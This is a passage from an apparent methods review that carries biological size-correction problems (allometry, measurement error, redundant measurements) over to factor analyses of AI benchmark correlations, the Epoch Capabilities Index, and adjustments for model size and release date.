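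Berner recommends regressing each trait on an independent measure of size, which can be the first component of a separate set of traits that the researcher will not correct. *Phenotypic integration of brain size and head morphology in Lake Tanganyika Cichlids* similarly measures body size by the first component of three traits (body length, head length and head width), then computes how far each species' brain weight departs from the weight expected at that size.

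This remedy works best for a single trait. If a researcher corrects several traits with the same reference set, any error in that set affects all of them and makes them correlate positively. In the model above, with k reference traits that are as noisy as the rest and follow size closely, the false correlation is about 1/(k + 1), or 0.25 for three reference traits and 0.09 for ten. Using many reference traits therefore matters as much as keeping them separate from the traits being corrected.

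### Measurement error in birds

Small components are also more vulnerable to measurement error. In *Measurement error revisited*, Perktaş and Gosler examined three examples from within and between bird populations, using external measurements such as wing and tarsus (lower leg) length. Relative measurement error affected the later components, which represent shape, substantially more than the first, which represents size.

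Independent errors of equal size add the same variance to every component, but the real variance differs greatly between components. In the male painted turtles, a random error of 1% in each shell measurement would make up 0.4% of the first component's variance but 28% of the third's. A researcher could therefore measure size almost perfectly with callipers that are too imprecise for studying shape.

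Perktaş and Gosler add that using very few measurements may make the problem worse, and that principal components are especially sensitive to sample size. For samples of 30 birds or fewer in which the error cannot be reduced, they recommend computing components from covariances instead of correlations. Using correlations standardises the measurements, which gives them all the same variance, including those that are mostly error.

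### Redundant skull measurements in antechinuses

Taking more measurements should help with both problems, but less so if the new ones repeat the old. Skull protocols often include several lengths along the same axis, each covering part of the total skull length. Viacava, Blomberg and Weisbecker (2023), in *The relative performance of geometric morphometrics and linear‐based methods*, compared four such protocols with a method that records the positions of anatomical landmarks. They used 136 skulls from three closely related groups of antechinuses, small insect-eating marsupials from eastern Australia. Three protocols had been developed for antechinuses, and the fourth, which was especially long, for bandicoots. The distances and the 412 landmarks came from the same 3D scans, so differences between the results do not come from using different animals.

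The researchers tried to assign each skull to its group from the raw data, after removing size by scaling, and after also removing allometry by regression. They scaled the linear measurements by dividing by the geometric mean. The first column of results gives the share of shape variation that size explained.

| Measurements | Shape variation explained by size | Correct, raw data | Correct, size removed | Correct, allometry also removed |
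|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol for *A. subtropicus* | 7.9% | 90.4% | 87.5% | 83.8% |
| Protocol for *A. agilis* | 14.4% | 90.4% | 85.3% | 76.5% |
| Protocol for *A. flavipes* | 11.3% | 87.5% | 86.0% | 75.7% |
| Protocol for bandicoots | 25.1% | 88.2% | 85.3% | 66.2% |
| 412 landmarks | 13.2% | 92.6% | 86.0% | 58.1% |

The five sets of measurements perform almost equally well before allometry is removed but very differently afterwards. Among the linear protocols, the long bandicoot list has the most allometry and loses the most accuracy. An earlier version of the paper, *Geometric morphometrics out-perform linear-based methods in the taxonomic resolution*, attributed this pattern to redundant measurements. Redundancy may be the cause, but the bandicoot list is also the only one designed for a different order of marsupials, and we can't separate the two explanations using a single protocol.

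The landmarks were not clearly better either. After allometry was removed, they classified only 58.1% of skulls correctly, compared with the 50% expected from always choosing the largest group. Yet the classifier's average confidence was 0.93. Viacava and colleagues consider whether it overfitted because it had too many variables for the number of skulls, since the landmark data needed 22 to 68 components and the linear data only 4 to 12. They prefer the explanation that landmarks allow a more accurate allometric correction, but high confidence with low accuracy fits overfitting better. Landmarks did better in *Bat Species Comparisons Based on External Morphology*, where they identified 94.7% of bats correctly and a method based on wing ratios had the lowest success rate, so their advantage may depend on the animals and the number of specimens.

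The antechinus data are also a reason not to equate the first component with size. Removing size by scaling reduced the first component's share of the variance from 79% to 19% for the landmarks, and from 73% to 38% for the bandicoot protocol. But for the three antechinus protocols, the first component still accounted for more than 70% of the variance after both size and allometry were removed. Something other than overall size dominated those measurements, and a researcher who dropped the first component a second time would have discarded it.

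### Causes that act through size, and related rows

Correcting for size can be a mistake even when size is measured accurately. Nakagawa, Kar and colleagues (2017), in *Divide and conquer*, point out that dividing by size ignores allometry and also creates what they call the intermediate outcome problem. Suppose extra food makes fish grow larger, and larger fish have larger brains. Adjusting brain weight for body size then removes the part of food's effect that works through growth. The adjusted figure shows only whether food affects brain weight in fish of the same size. Glazier, in *Complications with body-size correction in comparative biology*, notes that other factors can change both a trait and how it varies with size, and that the usual corrections do not fully separate these effects.

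Comparisons between species can also mislead because close relatives resemble each other and so are not independent observations. Revell (2009), in *Size-Correction and Principal Components for Interspecific Comparative Studies*, notes that researchers often allow for this in the final analysis but not in the size correction before it. Ignoring relatedness at that stage makes the estimates more variable and produces more false positives.

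Size correction subtracts one dominant variable from a table of correlated columns. The subtraction itself can create correlations among the residuals, so the right baseline for a residual correlation is often not zero. With three equally weighted columns, the baseline is −0.5, so an observed −0.4 would suggest a slight positive relation between the two columns. For less regular tables, an analyst can find the baseline by simulating data that contain only the dominant variable and independent noise, with the same dimensions and variances as the real table, and applying the same correction.

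## Surveys of benchmark correlations

Researchers need to know how much of the variation in benchmark scores a general factor explains, and whether other factors remain, before they subtract it as biologists subtract size from body measurements. Several groups have analyzed score matrices to find out, without adjusting for model size or age. They report between one and eight factors, partly because they studied different models and benchmarks and partly because they counted factors by different rules.

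### Three factors in 29 models

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analyzed the results of 29 models from the GPT-3 era on 27 of the 34 tasks in HELM, a public collection of test results. Most correlations between tasks were positive, with an average of 0.56.

The Hull method, which weighs a factor model's fit against its complexity, pointed to three factors: comprehension (33% of total variance), language modelling (31%) and reasoning (17%). Language modelling here means predicting the next word in a text. Models with instruction tuning, which is extra training in following requests, tended to score higher on reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on language modelling (−0.50), a trade-off that a single overall score would have hidden.

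The three-factor model fitted the data poorly. Its Tucker–Lewis index, a measure of fit, was 0.61, while researchers usually want at least 0.95. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) also notes that the fit falls short of the usual standard in social science. Burnell and colleagues had expected a poor fit with so few models, so they repeated the analysis with a Bayesian method that works better with small samples, and again found three factors.

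But the repeat used the same 29 models, and a few of them dominate the result. Two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT davinci score more than three standard deviations above average on reasoning, while the next-best model is only one above. In the published factor scores, those two models account for 78% of the variance in reasoning, and one small model, InstructGPT ada, accounts for more than half of the variance in language modelling. The differences between these models and the rest are real, but a table without those three models might well have produced different factors.

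### A general factor in 591 models

In 2024, Ilić and Gignac used a much larger sample in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They downloaded results for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Many models were near-copies of one another, so Ilić and Gignac removed those with similar scores or names until 591 remained. Less strict filtering, which left 1,599 or 2,415 models, gave very similar results.

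The study used twelve tests to represent four abilities from research on human intelligence: fluid reasoning, specialised knowledge, reading and writing, and quantitative knowledge. All 66 correlations between pairs of tests were positive, and they averaged 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for human test batteries.

The model with the four planned abilities had no interpretable solution, because some of its estimated variances were negative. Parallel analysis suggested one factor, but a one-factor model fit poorly, with a Tucker–Lewis index of 0.81. Ilić and Gignac settled on a model with a general factor for all twelve tests, one group factor for the knowledge and reading tests, and extra correlations within three pairs of tests. This raised the index to 0.98. The general factor accounts for 65.6% of total variance, compared with 40 to 50% in humans. Because they adjusted the model after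 seeing the data, its good fit is weaker evidence than it would be if they had specified the model in advance.

The choice of tests also makes a large general factor more likely. Nine of the twelve consist of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Three of those nine tests mix knowledge questions and correlate with one another at 0.98 or 0.99, so they are almost the same measurement. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that the narrow range of tests may have inflated the general factor.

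Tests' labels were poor predictors of which scores would correlate. The lowest correlation in the table, 0.35, is between two sets of questions from MMLU's elementary mathematics section, one meant to measure reasoning and the other mathematical knowledge. Correcting for the two sets' reliabilities, 0.74 and 0.87, raises the correlation only to 0.44.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Factor analysis works best when every model has a score on every benchmark, which is rare. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) instead fits a curve to whatever scores exist. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

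expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, for example, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model needs about 35 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

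When the curves of two benchmarks are known, a model's score on one can be used to predict its score on the other. If a model scores 60% on WeirdML, its implied capability is 145.4 + ln(0.6/0.4)/0.08, or about 150.5. The formula then predicts a score of 74% on ARC-AGI, even if nobody has tested the model on it. In practice, the fitting procedure estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so models with no benchmark in common can still be compared through other models.

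The scale is arbitrary. Adding ten points to every capability and every difficulty would not change the predictions, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The fitted curves explained on average 81% of the variance in scores for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% for those with more than 25. The current version also estimates the uncertainty in each model's value, and includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near the extremes give little information about capability.

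The index had 41 benchmarks in June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The number may have grown since, because Epoch AI had expanded the set of benchmarks it tracks by July, according to its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In the newsletter's November edition, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported a record value of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2.

Published values can change after a model's release. Lee put Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, while in October Mantell and Stewart (2026) put both it and Gemini 4 Argon at 166. Epoch AI refits the whole index as new scores arrive, so a model's value can shift slightly even if none of its own scores have changed.

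The index cannot show how many dimensions the scores have, because its formula assumes there is only one. The index also depends on the mix of benchmarks. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight, even though the questions would be the same. They also think their collection probably favours mathematics and reasoning.

### Epoch's correlations and "Claudiness"

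Epoch AI also publishes rank correlations between benchmarks, which compare the order of the models and so are unaffected by curved relationships. The median correlation is 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Sharing a category adds only about 0.1 to a typical correlation. Epoch AI's description reverses the 0.79 and 0.68 figures in one passage and lists the number of benchmarks as both 15 and 17.

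Individual correlations are much less certain than the median, because the benchmarks in each pair need only have at least five models in common. With five models, a correlation of 0.73 has an approximate 95% range of −0.4 to 0.98. A wide span of release dates can also raise correlations. One measure covers models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart will come out in the same order on almost any test.

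To look for dimensions beyond the first, Epoch AI ran a principal component analysis on the data behind the index. The preparation took several steps:

1. Keep only benchmarks created in 2023 or later, and models with at least eight scores.
2. Merge the different reasoning settings of each model, taking its best score on each benchmark.
3. Convert each score p to ln(p/(1 − p)), which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%.
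4. Fill in each missing score with an average from the five most similar models, giving closer models more weight.

The general component explains about half of the variance. The borderline second component has positive weights on benchmarks of office work and computer use, and negative weights on video comprehension, visual physics and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The five models that score highest on it are all Claude models, and the five that score lowest are all from OpenAI, so the analysis calls it "Claudiness".

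Filling in missing scores can make benchmarks look more correlated than they are. Suppose two benchmarks correlate at 0.8, half the scores on each are missing, and each gap is filled with the average score of five similar models. If those models have the same general standing as the model with the gap, the average preserves the shared part of the score but only about a fifth of the variance specific to the benchmark, and the correlation rises to about 0.87. Poorly matched models would add noise and lower the correlation. Filling in scores could also exaggerate a contrast between developers if the models most similar to a Claude model are other Claude models.

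The contrast between developers does not depend entirely on the filled-in scores. Ho and colleagues fitted their curves only to actual scores and compared each score with its prediction. Several Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. The two analyses agree, but they are not independent because they use nearly the same data.

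### Eight factors in 44 benchmarks

In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) avoided missing scores by running the tests themselves. They tested 60 models from 24 families on 44 benchmarks, using three differently worded prompts for each task and averaging the results. Another AI model, DeepSeek-R1, graded the 19 tasks that required written answers.

They extracted factors from the shared variance only and applied varimax, a rotation that keeps the factors uncorrelated and pushes each loading towards either zero or a high value. To decide how many to retain, they combined Kaiser's rule with a requirement that the factors explain 85% of the variance. Eight remained. Language models proposed names for them, which the researchers then refined:

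| Factor | Typical tasks |
|---|---|
| General language understanding | Detecting paraphrases, judging the sentiment of film reviews |
| Entailment and bias | Deciding whether one sentence follows from another |
| Long-document comprehension | Summarising news, answering questions about a document |
| Truthful instruction following | Writing answers that avoid common misconceptions |
| Specialised knowledge | Medical exam questions |
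| Social and ethical judgement | Recognising toxic comments |
| Precision and fidelity | Faithful summaries, mathematics problems |
| Graduate-level reasoning | Graduate-level science questions |

The factors often don't correspond to task format. GPQA and TriviaQA are both question-answering benchmarks, but GPQA loads mainly on graduate-level reasoning and TriviaQA on a mixture that Maimon and colleagues associate partly with finding evidence in documents.

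Some of the eight factors are better supported than others. No task has a loading above 0.38 on social and ethical judgement, so this factor explains at most 14% of the variance in any task. On truthful instruction following, Gemini 1.5 Pro scores 5.2 standard deviations above average and accounts for nearly half of the factor's variance in a sample of 60 models.

Maimon and colleagues tested their eight-factor solution by refitting it. With six or seven factors, some skills merged or disappeared. With nine or ten, the original eight rotated by at most 26° and the additional factors seemed redundant. Leaving out a random 30% of the models rotated the factors by less than 14°. Factors produced by chance alone would probably have moved further, although each refit kept most of the original models.

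### Why the counts run from one to eight

Two other surveys agree with Ilić and Gignac's parallel analysis. Zhu found one factor in 96 complete configurations, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports one factor with 75% of total variance. All the surveys that relied on parallel analysis found one clear dimension:

| Survey | Models | Benchmarks | Rule for retaining factors | Number retained |
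|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Hull method | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Parallel analysis | 1, plus a group factor in the final model |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
| Epoch AI | Those with 8 or more scores | Those from 2023 or later | Parallel analysis | 1, with a borderline second |
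| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser's rule and 85% of variance | 8 |

Rules for deciding how many factors to retain can disagree even about the same data. In the correlations that Ilić and Gignac published, the first eigenvalue is about 9.14, the second is about 1.04, and the rest are below one. Kaiser's rule, which retains factors with eigenvalues above one, would retain two. Parallel analysis retains only one, because the second-largest eigenvalue in random data with the same 591 rows and 12 columns would be about 1.2.

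The disputed component's eigenvalue is no larger than chance could produce, but the component is easy to interpret because it contrasts the five mathematics tests with the seven tests of reading, knowledge and common sense. The one-factor model also fitted badly, so the tests probably do have structure beyond the general factor.

Kaiser's rule errs in the other direction, retaining too many factors, when a table has many benchmarks and few models. Suppose 44 benchmarks depend on a single factor and all correlate at 0.5. By the standard formula for eigenvalues of random data, a sample of 60 models would produce about seven more eigenvalues above one by chance, so Kaiser's rule would retain about eight factors where only one exists. If the correlations were 0.7, it would usually retain one. Requiring the components to explain 85% of total variance would be worse. With correlations of 0.5, this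 would take 31 principal components, and all but the first would consist of variance specific to single benchmarks. The stability of Maimon and colleagues' factors is therefore better evidence for them than the rule that selected them.

After choosing the number of factors, an analyst can rotate them without changing the fit. Suppose every benchmark loads 0.8 on a general factor, and half of them load 0.4 and the other half −0.4 on a second factor. The two factors explain 64% and 16% of total variance. Varimax rotation would turn them by 45°, so that each benchmark loads 0.85 on one factor and 0.28 on the other. Each factor would then explain 40%, and the general factor would seem to have disappeared, although the correlations between benchmarks are the same.

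The even split between Burnell and colleagues' comprehension and language modelling factors is therefore not evidence against a general factor. They allowed their factors to correlate, and all three correlations were positive, from 0.22 to 0.51, which is consistent with a general factor.

Small samples of models produce larger chance eigenvalues. For unrelated benchmarks, Braeken and van Assen's formula gives an upper limit of 3.9 with 29 models and 27 tasks, but 1.3 with 591 models and 12 tests. An unusual model also has more influence in a small table, as the InstructGPT models did. Adding models helps less if they are variants of a few originals, which is why Ilić and Gignac removed so many.

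**Missing scores.** Surveys that keep only models with a score on every benchmark exclude models that few people have tested. Surveys that fill in missing scores from similar models depend on how close the match is. Neither choice has a predictable effect on the number of factors, so running the analysis both ways is worthwhile where the data allow it.

**The choice of benchmarks.** A survey cannot find a factor for an ability that none of its tests measure, and it needs several related tests to distinguish a group factor from variance specific to one benchmark. Four language modelling tasks define Burnell and colleagues' factor of that name. Epoch AI's Claudiness depends on benchmarks for computer use and vision, which Ilić and Gignac's text-only tests did not include. The surveys can therefore report different factors and each be correct for the benchmarks it analysed.

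### One index or several factors

Ho and colleagues accept that a single number cannot fully describe a model's capabilities. Because methods for combining benchmarks were still largely untested, they started with the simplest formula to see whether it would be informative. They wanted a common scale that could track progress across benchmarks of different difficulty, because each benchmark is useful for only a short time. Early models all score zero on a very hard benchmark, and recent models all get nearly full marks on an easy one.

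The index can also predict results that it doesn't include. Ho and colleagues compared it with models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a human. The index explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon, while the median for individual benchmarks was 62%, among the 18 with enough data. Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test, since both are meant to measure a broad ability that is useful for many tasks, and warns that a highly specialised model may get a low value even if it is very capable in its own field.

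Maimon and colleagues argue that users choosing a model need to know things that a single score can't show. They compare two models with almost identical ratings (1322 and 1316) on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. The two models have very different strengths across the eight factors.

The factors are less useful for ranking models overall. Across 13 models, the average of the eight factor scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the Arena ratings, while a plain average of the benchmark scores reached 0.86. Maimon and colleagues reply that a few tasks that happen to suit Arena voters drive the higher figure, and that the factors show which abilities those voters reward or overlook.

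Including people in the comparison strengthens the case for several dimensions. Most people solve nearly all the puzzles in ARC-AGI but do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. A single scale cannot place people above these models on one test and below them on the other. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) therefore extends the index to four abilities: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-answering tests. The extended model predicted left-out scores much better than a single axis did, although some of that advantage may come from the human results.

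The four abilities depend on assumptions as well as scores, because only 6% of the table had entries. Repeated runs of the analysis produced different sets of abilities until the researchers required human experts to be at least as good as generalists at everything and assumed that a new model usually improves on its predecessor. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups and some older models differently.

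Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. *Domain-specific ECI* describes how they are rescaled to the same two reference models, so a model with a mathematics value of 170 performs on mathematics benchmarks as one would expect of a model with a general value of 170. In Lee's comparison, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 overall by 166 to 164, and its mathematics value of 170 was a record, but Claude led in software engineering by 167 to 164. Astra's mathematics value was therefore six points higher than its software engineering value. This is a substantial difference, since six extra points would raise an expected score from 50% to 78% on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI.

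## Studies that adjust for model size or release date

Most surveys of benchmark correlations pool models of very different ages and sizes. Newer models tend to score higher on almost everything, and so do models with more parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The general factor in these surveys could therefore be a broad capability, or it could just reflect release date or parameter count. Researchers can test this by removing the part of each score that date or size predicts and checking whether the remaining parts still correlate.

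### How mixing release dates raises correlations

Suppose that models come out in cohorts, each a group released around the same time, and that all of them take two benchmarks. Within a cohort, scores on each benchmark have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the two benchmarks correlate at only 0.2. From one cohort to the next, the average scores on both benchmarks move together, and these averages have a standard deviation of 10 points. Pooling the cohorts adds up the two sources of variation:

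| | Within cohorts | Between cohort averages | All models pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of each benchmark | 25 | 100 | 125 |
| Covariance of the two | 5 | 100 | 105 |
| Correlation | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.84 |

The pooled correlation is 105/125, or 0.84. With twelve benchmarks of this kind, the first component would account for 85% of total variance in the pooled table but only 27% within a cohort. If we don't know when a model came out, its score on one benchmark predicts its score on the other very well. But the pooled correlation is of very little use for predicting how two models released in the same month will differ.

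Researchers who study ageing have the same problem. In *Cross-sectional analysis of time-dependent data*, Hofer, Flaherty and Hoffman showed by algebra and simulation that two abilities can correlate in a sample of mixed ages even if how fast a person changes in one is unrelated to how fast they change in the other. They called this mean-induced association and proposed comparing people within narrow age groups.

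AI researchers can likewise compare models within a narrow range of dates. If that leaves too few models, they can regress each benchmark on release date and correlate the residuals. For a straight-line regression on date t, the correlation between the residuals of benchmarks j and k is

adjusted r = (rⱼₖ − rⱼₜ × rₖₜ) / √((1 − rⱼₜ²)(1 − rₖₜ²))

In the example, the cohort accounts for 100/125, or 80%, of each benchmark's variance. Adjusting for it gives a correlation of (0.84 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80) = 0.2, which matches the within-cohort correlation. Biologists use the same regression to correct for body size. Release date and parameter count are not calculated from the benchmark scores, so adjusting for them avoids the false negative correlations that appear when a researcher drops the first component.

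### Kearns's adjustment for parameter count

Earlier results gave Ryan Kearns reason to suspect that general factors mostly reflect model size. In the 29 models that Burnell and colleagues analysed, the comprehension factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of parameter count. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, size explained a quarter of the variance in the general factor. Kearns's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tests the idea on 4,395 models with under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters.

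The scores come from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ran the same tests on every model. Kearns used 19 subtasks from one of its benchmarks, BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of tasks on which no language model had beaten the average human rater when researchers compiled it. The subtasks range from evaluating logical formulas to recognising sarcasm, and all are multiple-choice. For each one, Kearns fitted a curve that predicts the score from size:

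expected score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−α(log n − β)))

Here n is the parameter count and c is the score expected from guessing, while β sets where the curve rises and α how steeply. Size explained between 12% and 52% of the variance in subtask scores. Subtracting the predicted scores changed the correlations as follows:

| | Raw scores | After adjusting for size |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between subtasks | 0.64 | 0.48 |
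| First eigenvalue | 11.70 | 9.34 |
| First eigenvalue as a share of 19 | 62% | 49% |
| Factors retained by parallel analysis | 5 | 6 |

Adjusting for size lowers the average correlation by only a quarter, from 0.64 to 0.48. The formula for adjusted correlations shows roughly why it does not fall further. If size explained the same fraction of the variance in every subtask, that fraction would have to be 64% to bring the correlation down to zero, and size explains less than that in every subtask. A fraction of about 31% would produce the drop to 0.48.

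Parameter count is an incomplete measure of scale, though. Two models with the same number of parameters can be trained on very different amounts of text, so some of the remaining correlation could still come from scale. *Sloth* (2024) assumes that a few underlying skills depend on both parameters and training tokens (small pieces of text), and that model families differ in how efficiently they turn computation into skill. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) also uses both quantities, along with the product of their logarithms, and gives each family its own abilities. Adjusting Kearns's table in a similar way would show how much of the 0.48 remains after accounting for training text.

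### Whether the general factor is only size

Kearns next built size into the factor model itself. In this structured capabilities model, each of five factors depends on the logarithm of parameter count and also has a part that size does not explain. Because scores rise along a curve and not a straight line, Kearns also transformed them to

ln((score − c) / (1 − score))

apart from a shift and a scale for each subtask. With or without the size term, and with raw or transformed scores, there are four models to compare. The RMSEA in the last column is a measure of misfit, so lower is better:

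| Scores | Size term | Shares of common variance, largest factors | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | No | 72%, 16% | 0.088 |
| Raw | Yes | Not given | 0.089 |
| Transformed | No | 41%, 37%, 14% | 0.062 |
| Transformed | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% | 0.068 |

The plain model uses raw scores and has no size term. One factor dominates in it, and size explains 47% of that factor's variance. In the structured model, the two largest factors are about equal. Kearns concludes from this contrast that the general factor is "illusory" and best explained as a proxy for scale.

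But the model with transformed scores and no size term has almost the same split as the structured model, so the fall from 72% to 41% probably comes from the transformation, not from accounting for size. In Zhu's data, however, a similar transformation raised the first factor's share from 74.5% to 91.8%.

The size term does not improve the fit by RMSEA either. It does improve the Akaike information criterion, which weighs a statistical model's likelihood against its complexity, by about 3,300 for the transformed scores. An AI model's size therefore helps predict its scores, but this would also be true if larger models had more genuine general capability.

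Kearns also allowed the factors to correlate, as Burnell and colleagues had, so the even split does not rule out a general factor. *Regularized Exploratory Bifactor Analysis With Small Sample Sizes* describes a standard way to recover such a factor, the Schmid–Leiman transformation. The analyst fits a higher-level general factor to the correlations among the factors, then divides each subtask's loading between it and a group factor.

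Suppose three factors each account for a third of common variance and correlate with one another at 0.7. Each then loads √0.7, or 0.84, on a higher-level general factor. A subtask that loads 0.8 on its own factor loads 0.8 × 0.84 = 0.67 on the general factor and 0.8 × √0.3 = 0.44 on the group factor. The squared loadings are the shares of the subtask's variance that each explains, 45% and 19%. The general factor therefore accounts for 70% of common variance, although none of the original three accounted for more than a third.

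Kearns's three largest factors all rise with model size, and size explains 38%, 55% and 42% of their variance. That alone would make the factors correlate at roughly 0.4 to 0.5. The structured model therefore still includes a common influence on all the main factors, but now as the size term.

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (*AI Cartography*, 2026) also kept a general factor in their preferred model of the same leaderboard, and found that this factor rises reliably with model size. They note that many of the leaderboard's entries are variants of a few base models. Unlike Ilić and Gignac, Kearns did not filter out these variants, so the 4,395 rows in Kearns's data are far from independent.

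### Predicting a subtask that the analysis left out

Kearns's second experiment compared how well different estimates of capability predict new scores. For each of the 19 subtasks, Kearns estimated capabilities from the other 18 and fitted their relation to the remaining subtask using the lowest 80% of its scores. The aim was then to predict the top 20%. The average squared errors, on the transformed scale, were:

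| Method | Average error on the top 20% |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities model | 1.156 |
| Five principal components | 1.473 |
| Parameter count alone | 3.561 |

The structured model did better than the principal components on average and on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but the difference in average error was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). About 70% of the average gain came from a single subtask, Temporal Sequences. Without that subtask, the average error is 0.89 for the structured model and 0.99 for the principal components.

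Kearns's significance test treated the two sets of errors as unrelated samples. A paired test, which compares the methods subtask by subtask, suits this design better. It gives a p-value of about 0.18 on the published errors, which is still weak evidence that the methods differ in accuracy. Even a clear difference would not have shown that separating out size was the reason, because the methods also differ in whether they use factors or components and whether they use transformed or raw scores.

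In the experiment, parameter count alone had the largest prediction error on all 19 subtasks, and its average error was about three times that of the structured model. Some of this gap is expected, since five dimensions can capture more than one can. But if the general factor were merely size, a model's scores on other subtasks would not improve the predictions so much.

### Krakauer's adjustment for release date

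Krakauer adjusted for date instead, by fitting a straight line through each benchmark's scores over time. For five benchmarks and 19 models, the lines accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance in scores, depending on the benchmark. All ten correlations between the residuals were still positive, and the first component's share of total variance fell from 90% to 77%. With four benchmarks and 22 models, that share fell from 93% to 81%.

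These falls look small partly because the shares are percentages of different totals. In the five-benchmark table, removing the time trend eliminated roughly half to three-quarters of each benchmark's variance. The 77% is a share of what was left, which is somewhere between 22% and 41% of the original variance. Much of what the models had in common was therefore a shared rise over time, but the remaining differences are still mostly one-dimensional.

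A straight line may also fail to remove all of the trend. If progress sped up on all the benchmarks at once, a model's scores would deviate from the fitted lines in the same direction, and the residuals would correlate. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) does not assume a shape for the trend. It divides 53 models into those released before and after October 2024 and recalculates each finding in both halves. This makes the samples smaller, and each half still contains some progress.

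Zhu's date adjustment lowered the first factor's share of common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for the drop includes zero.

### Whether the general factor has weakened

Krakauer also looked for changes over time by analysing each release period separately. The four benchmarks were MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (programming). The last column of the table is calculated from the first component's share. Four benchmarks have a total variance of 4, so the second eigenvalue can be at most 4 minus the first.

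| Release period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share | Second eigenvalue, as reported | Highest possible second eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% | 1.24 | 0.84 |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% | 1.88 | 1.44 |

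The first component's share peaks at 92%, then falls to 64% as reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1 arrive. These models work through a problem at length before answering. In Krakauer's account, developers at first all trained ever larger models on more data, which improved every skill together, and then began to specialise, for example in long reasoning or tool use.

The second eigenvalues reported for the first and last periods are impossible given the stated shares. The likely cause is that one step divided by the number of models, n, and another by n − 1, which would inflate every eigenvalue by n/(n − 1). Correcting for this gives about 0.83 for the first period and 1.41 for the last, both consistent with the stated shares. It also changes the two middle values to about 0.24 and 0.42, which match Krakauer's appendix. After the correction, the second eigenvalue still passes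 Kaiser's rule in the last period but no longer does in the first.

The groups are too small to support much of this interpretation. Three models can produce at most two nonzero eigenvalues, whatever their scores. When Krakauer randomly shuffled the scores of seven models, the first component explained at least 64% of the variance in about one run in twenty. Four models would reach that level by chance more often, so the four-model group's 64% is not good evidence that the general factor has weakened, or even that one exists among those models.

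The 92% figure comes from eight models and the 80% figure from seven. For a single pair of benchmarks, correlations of 0.90 and 0.73 in samples this small differ by less than one standard error on the usual scale for comparing correlations. Averaging over the six pairs reduces the uncertainty only a little, because all six correlations are calculated from the same models. When a fifth benchmark of graduate-level science questions is included, the fall is from 92% to 77%, but each figure comes from only seven models.

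Even a real fall in correlations could occur without specialisation, because correlations also drop when models become more alike in general capability while each benchmark's own variation stays the same. If the standard deviation of general capability fell by 45% and nothing else changed, a correlation of 0.90 would fall to 0.73.

The models probably did become more alike, because the first of these two periods lasted 13 months and the second only six. Krakauer considers the trend within a period negligible, but MATH scores rose by an average of 34 points a year across the whole dataset. The average score on the five benchmarks also rose from 59% to 80%, which left the strongest models less room to differ.

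Pooling models from different release dates hides any decline in the first component's share of the variance. When Krakauer added models to the table in order of release, that share stayed above 90% for the same four benchmarks and ended at 93%, as one would expect from the example of the invented cohorts.

### What an adjustment for date or size removes

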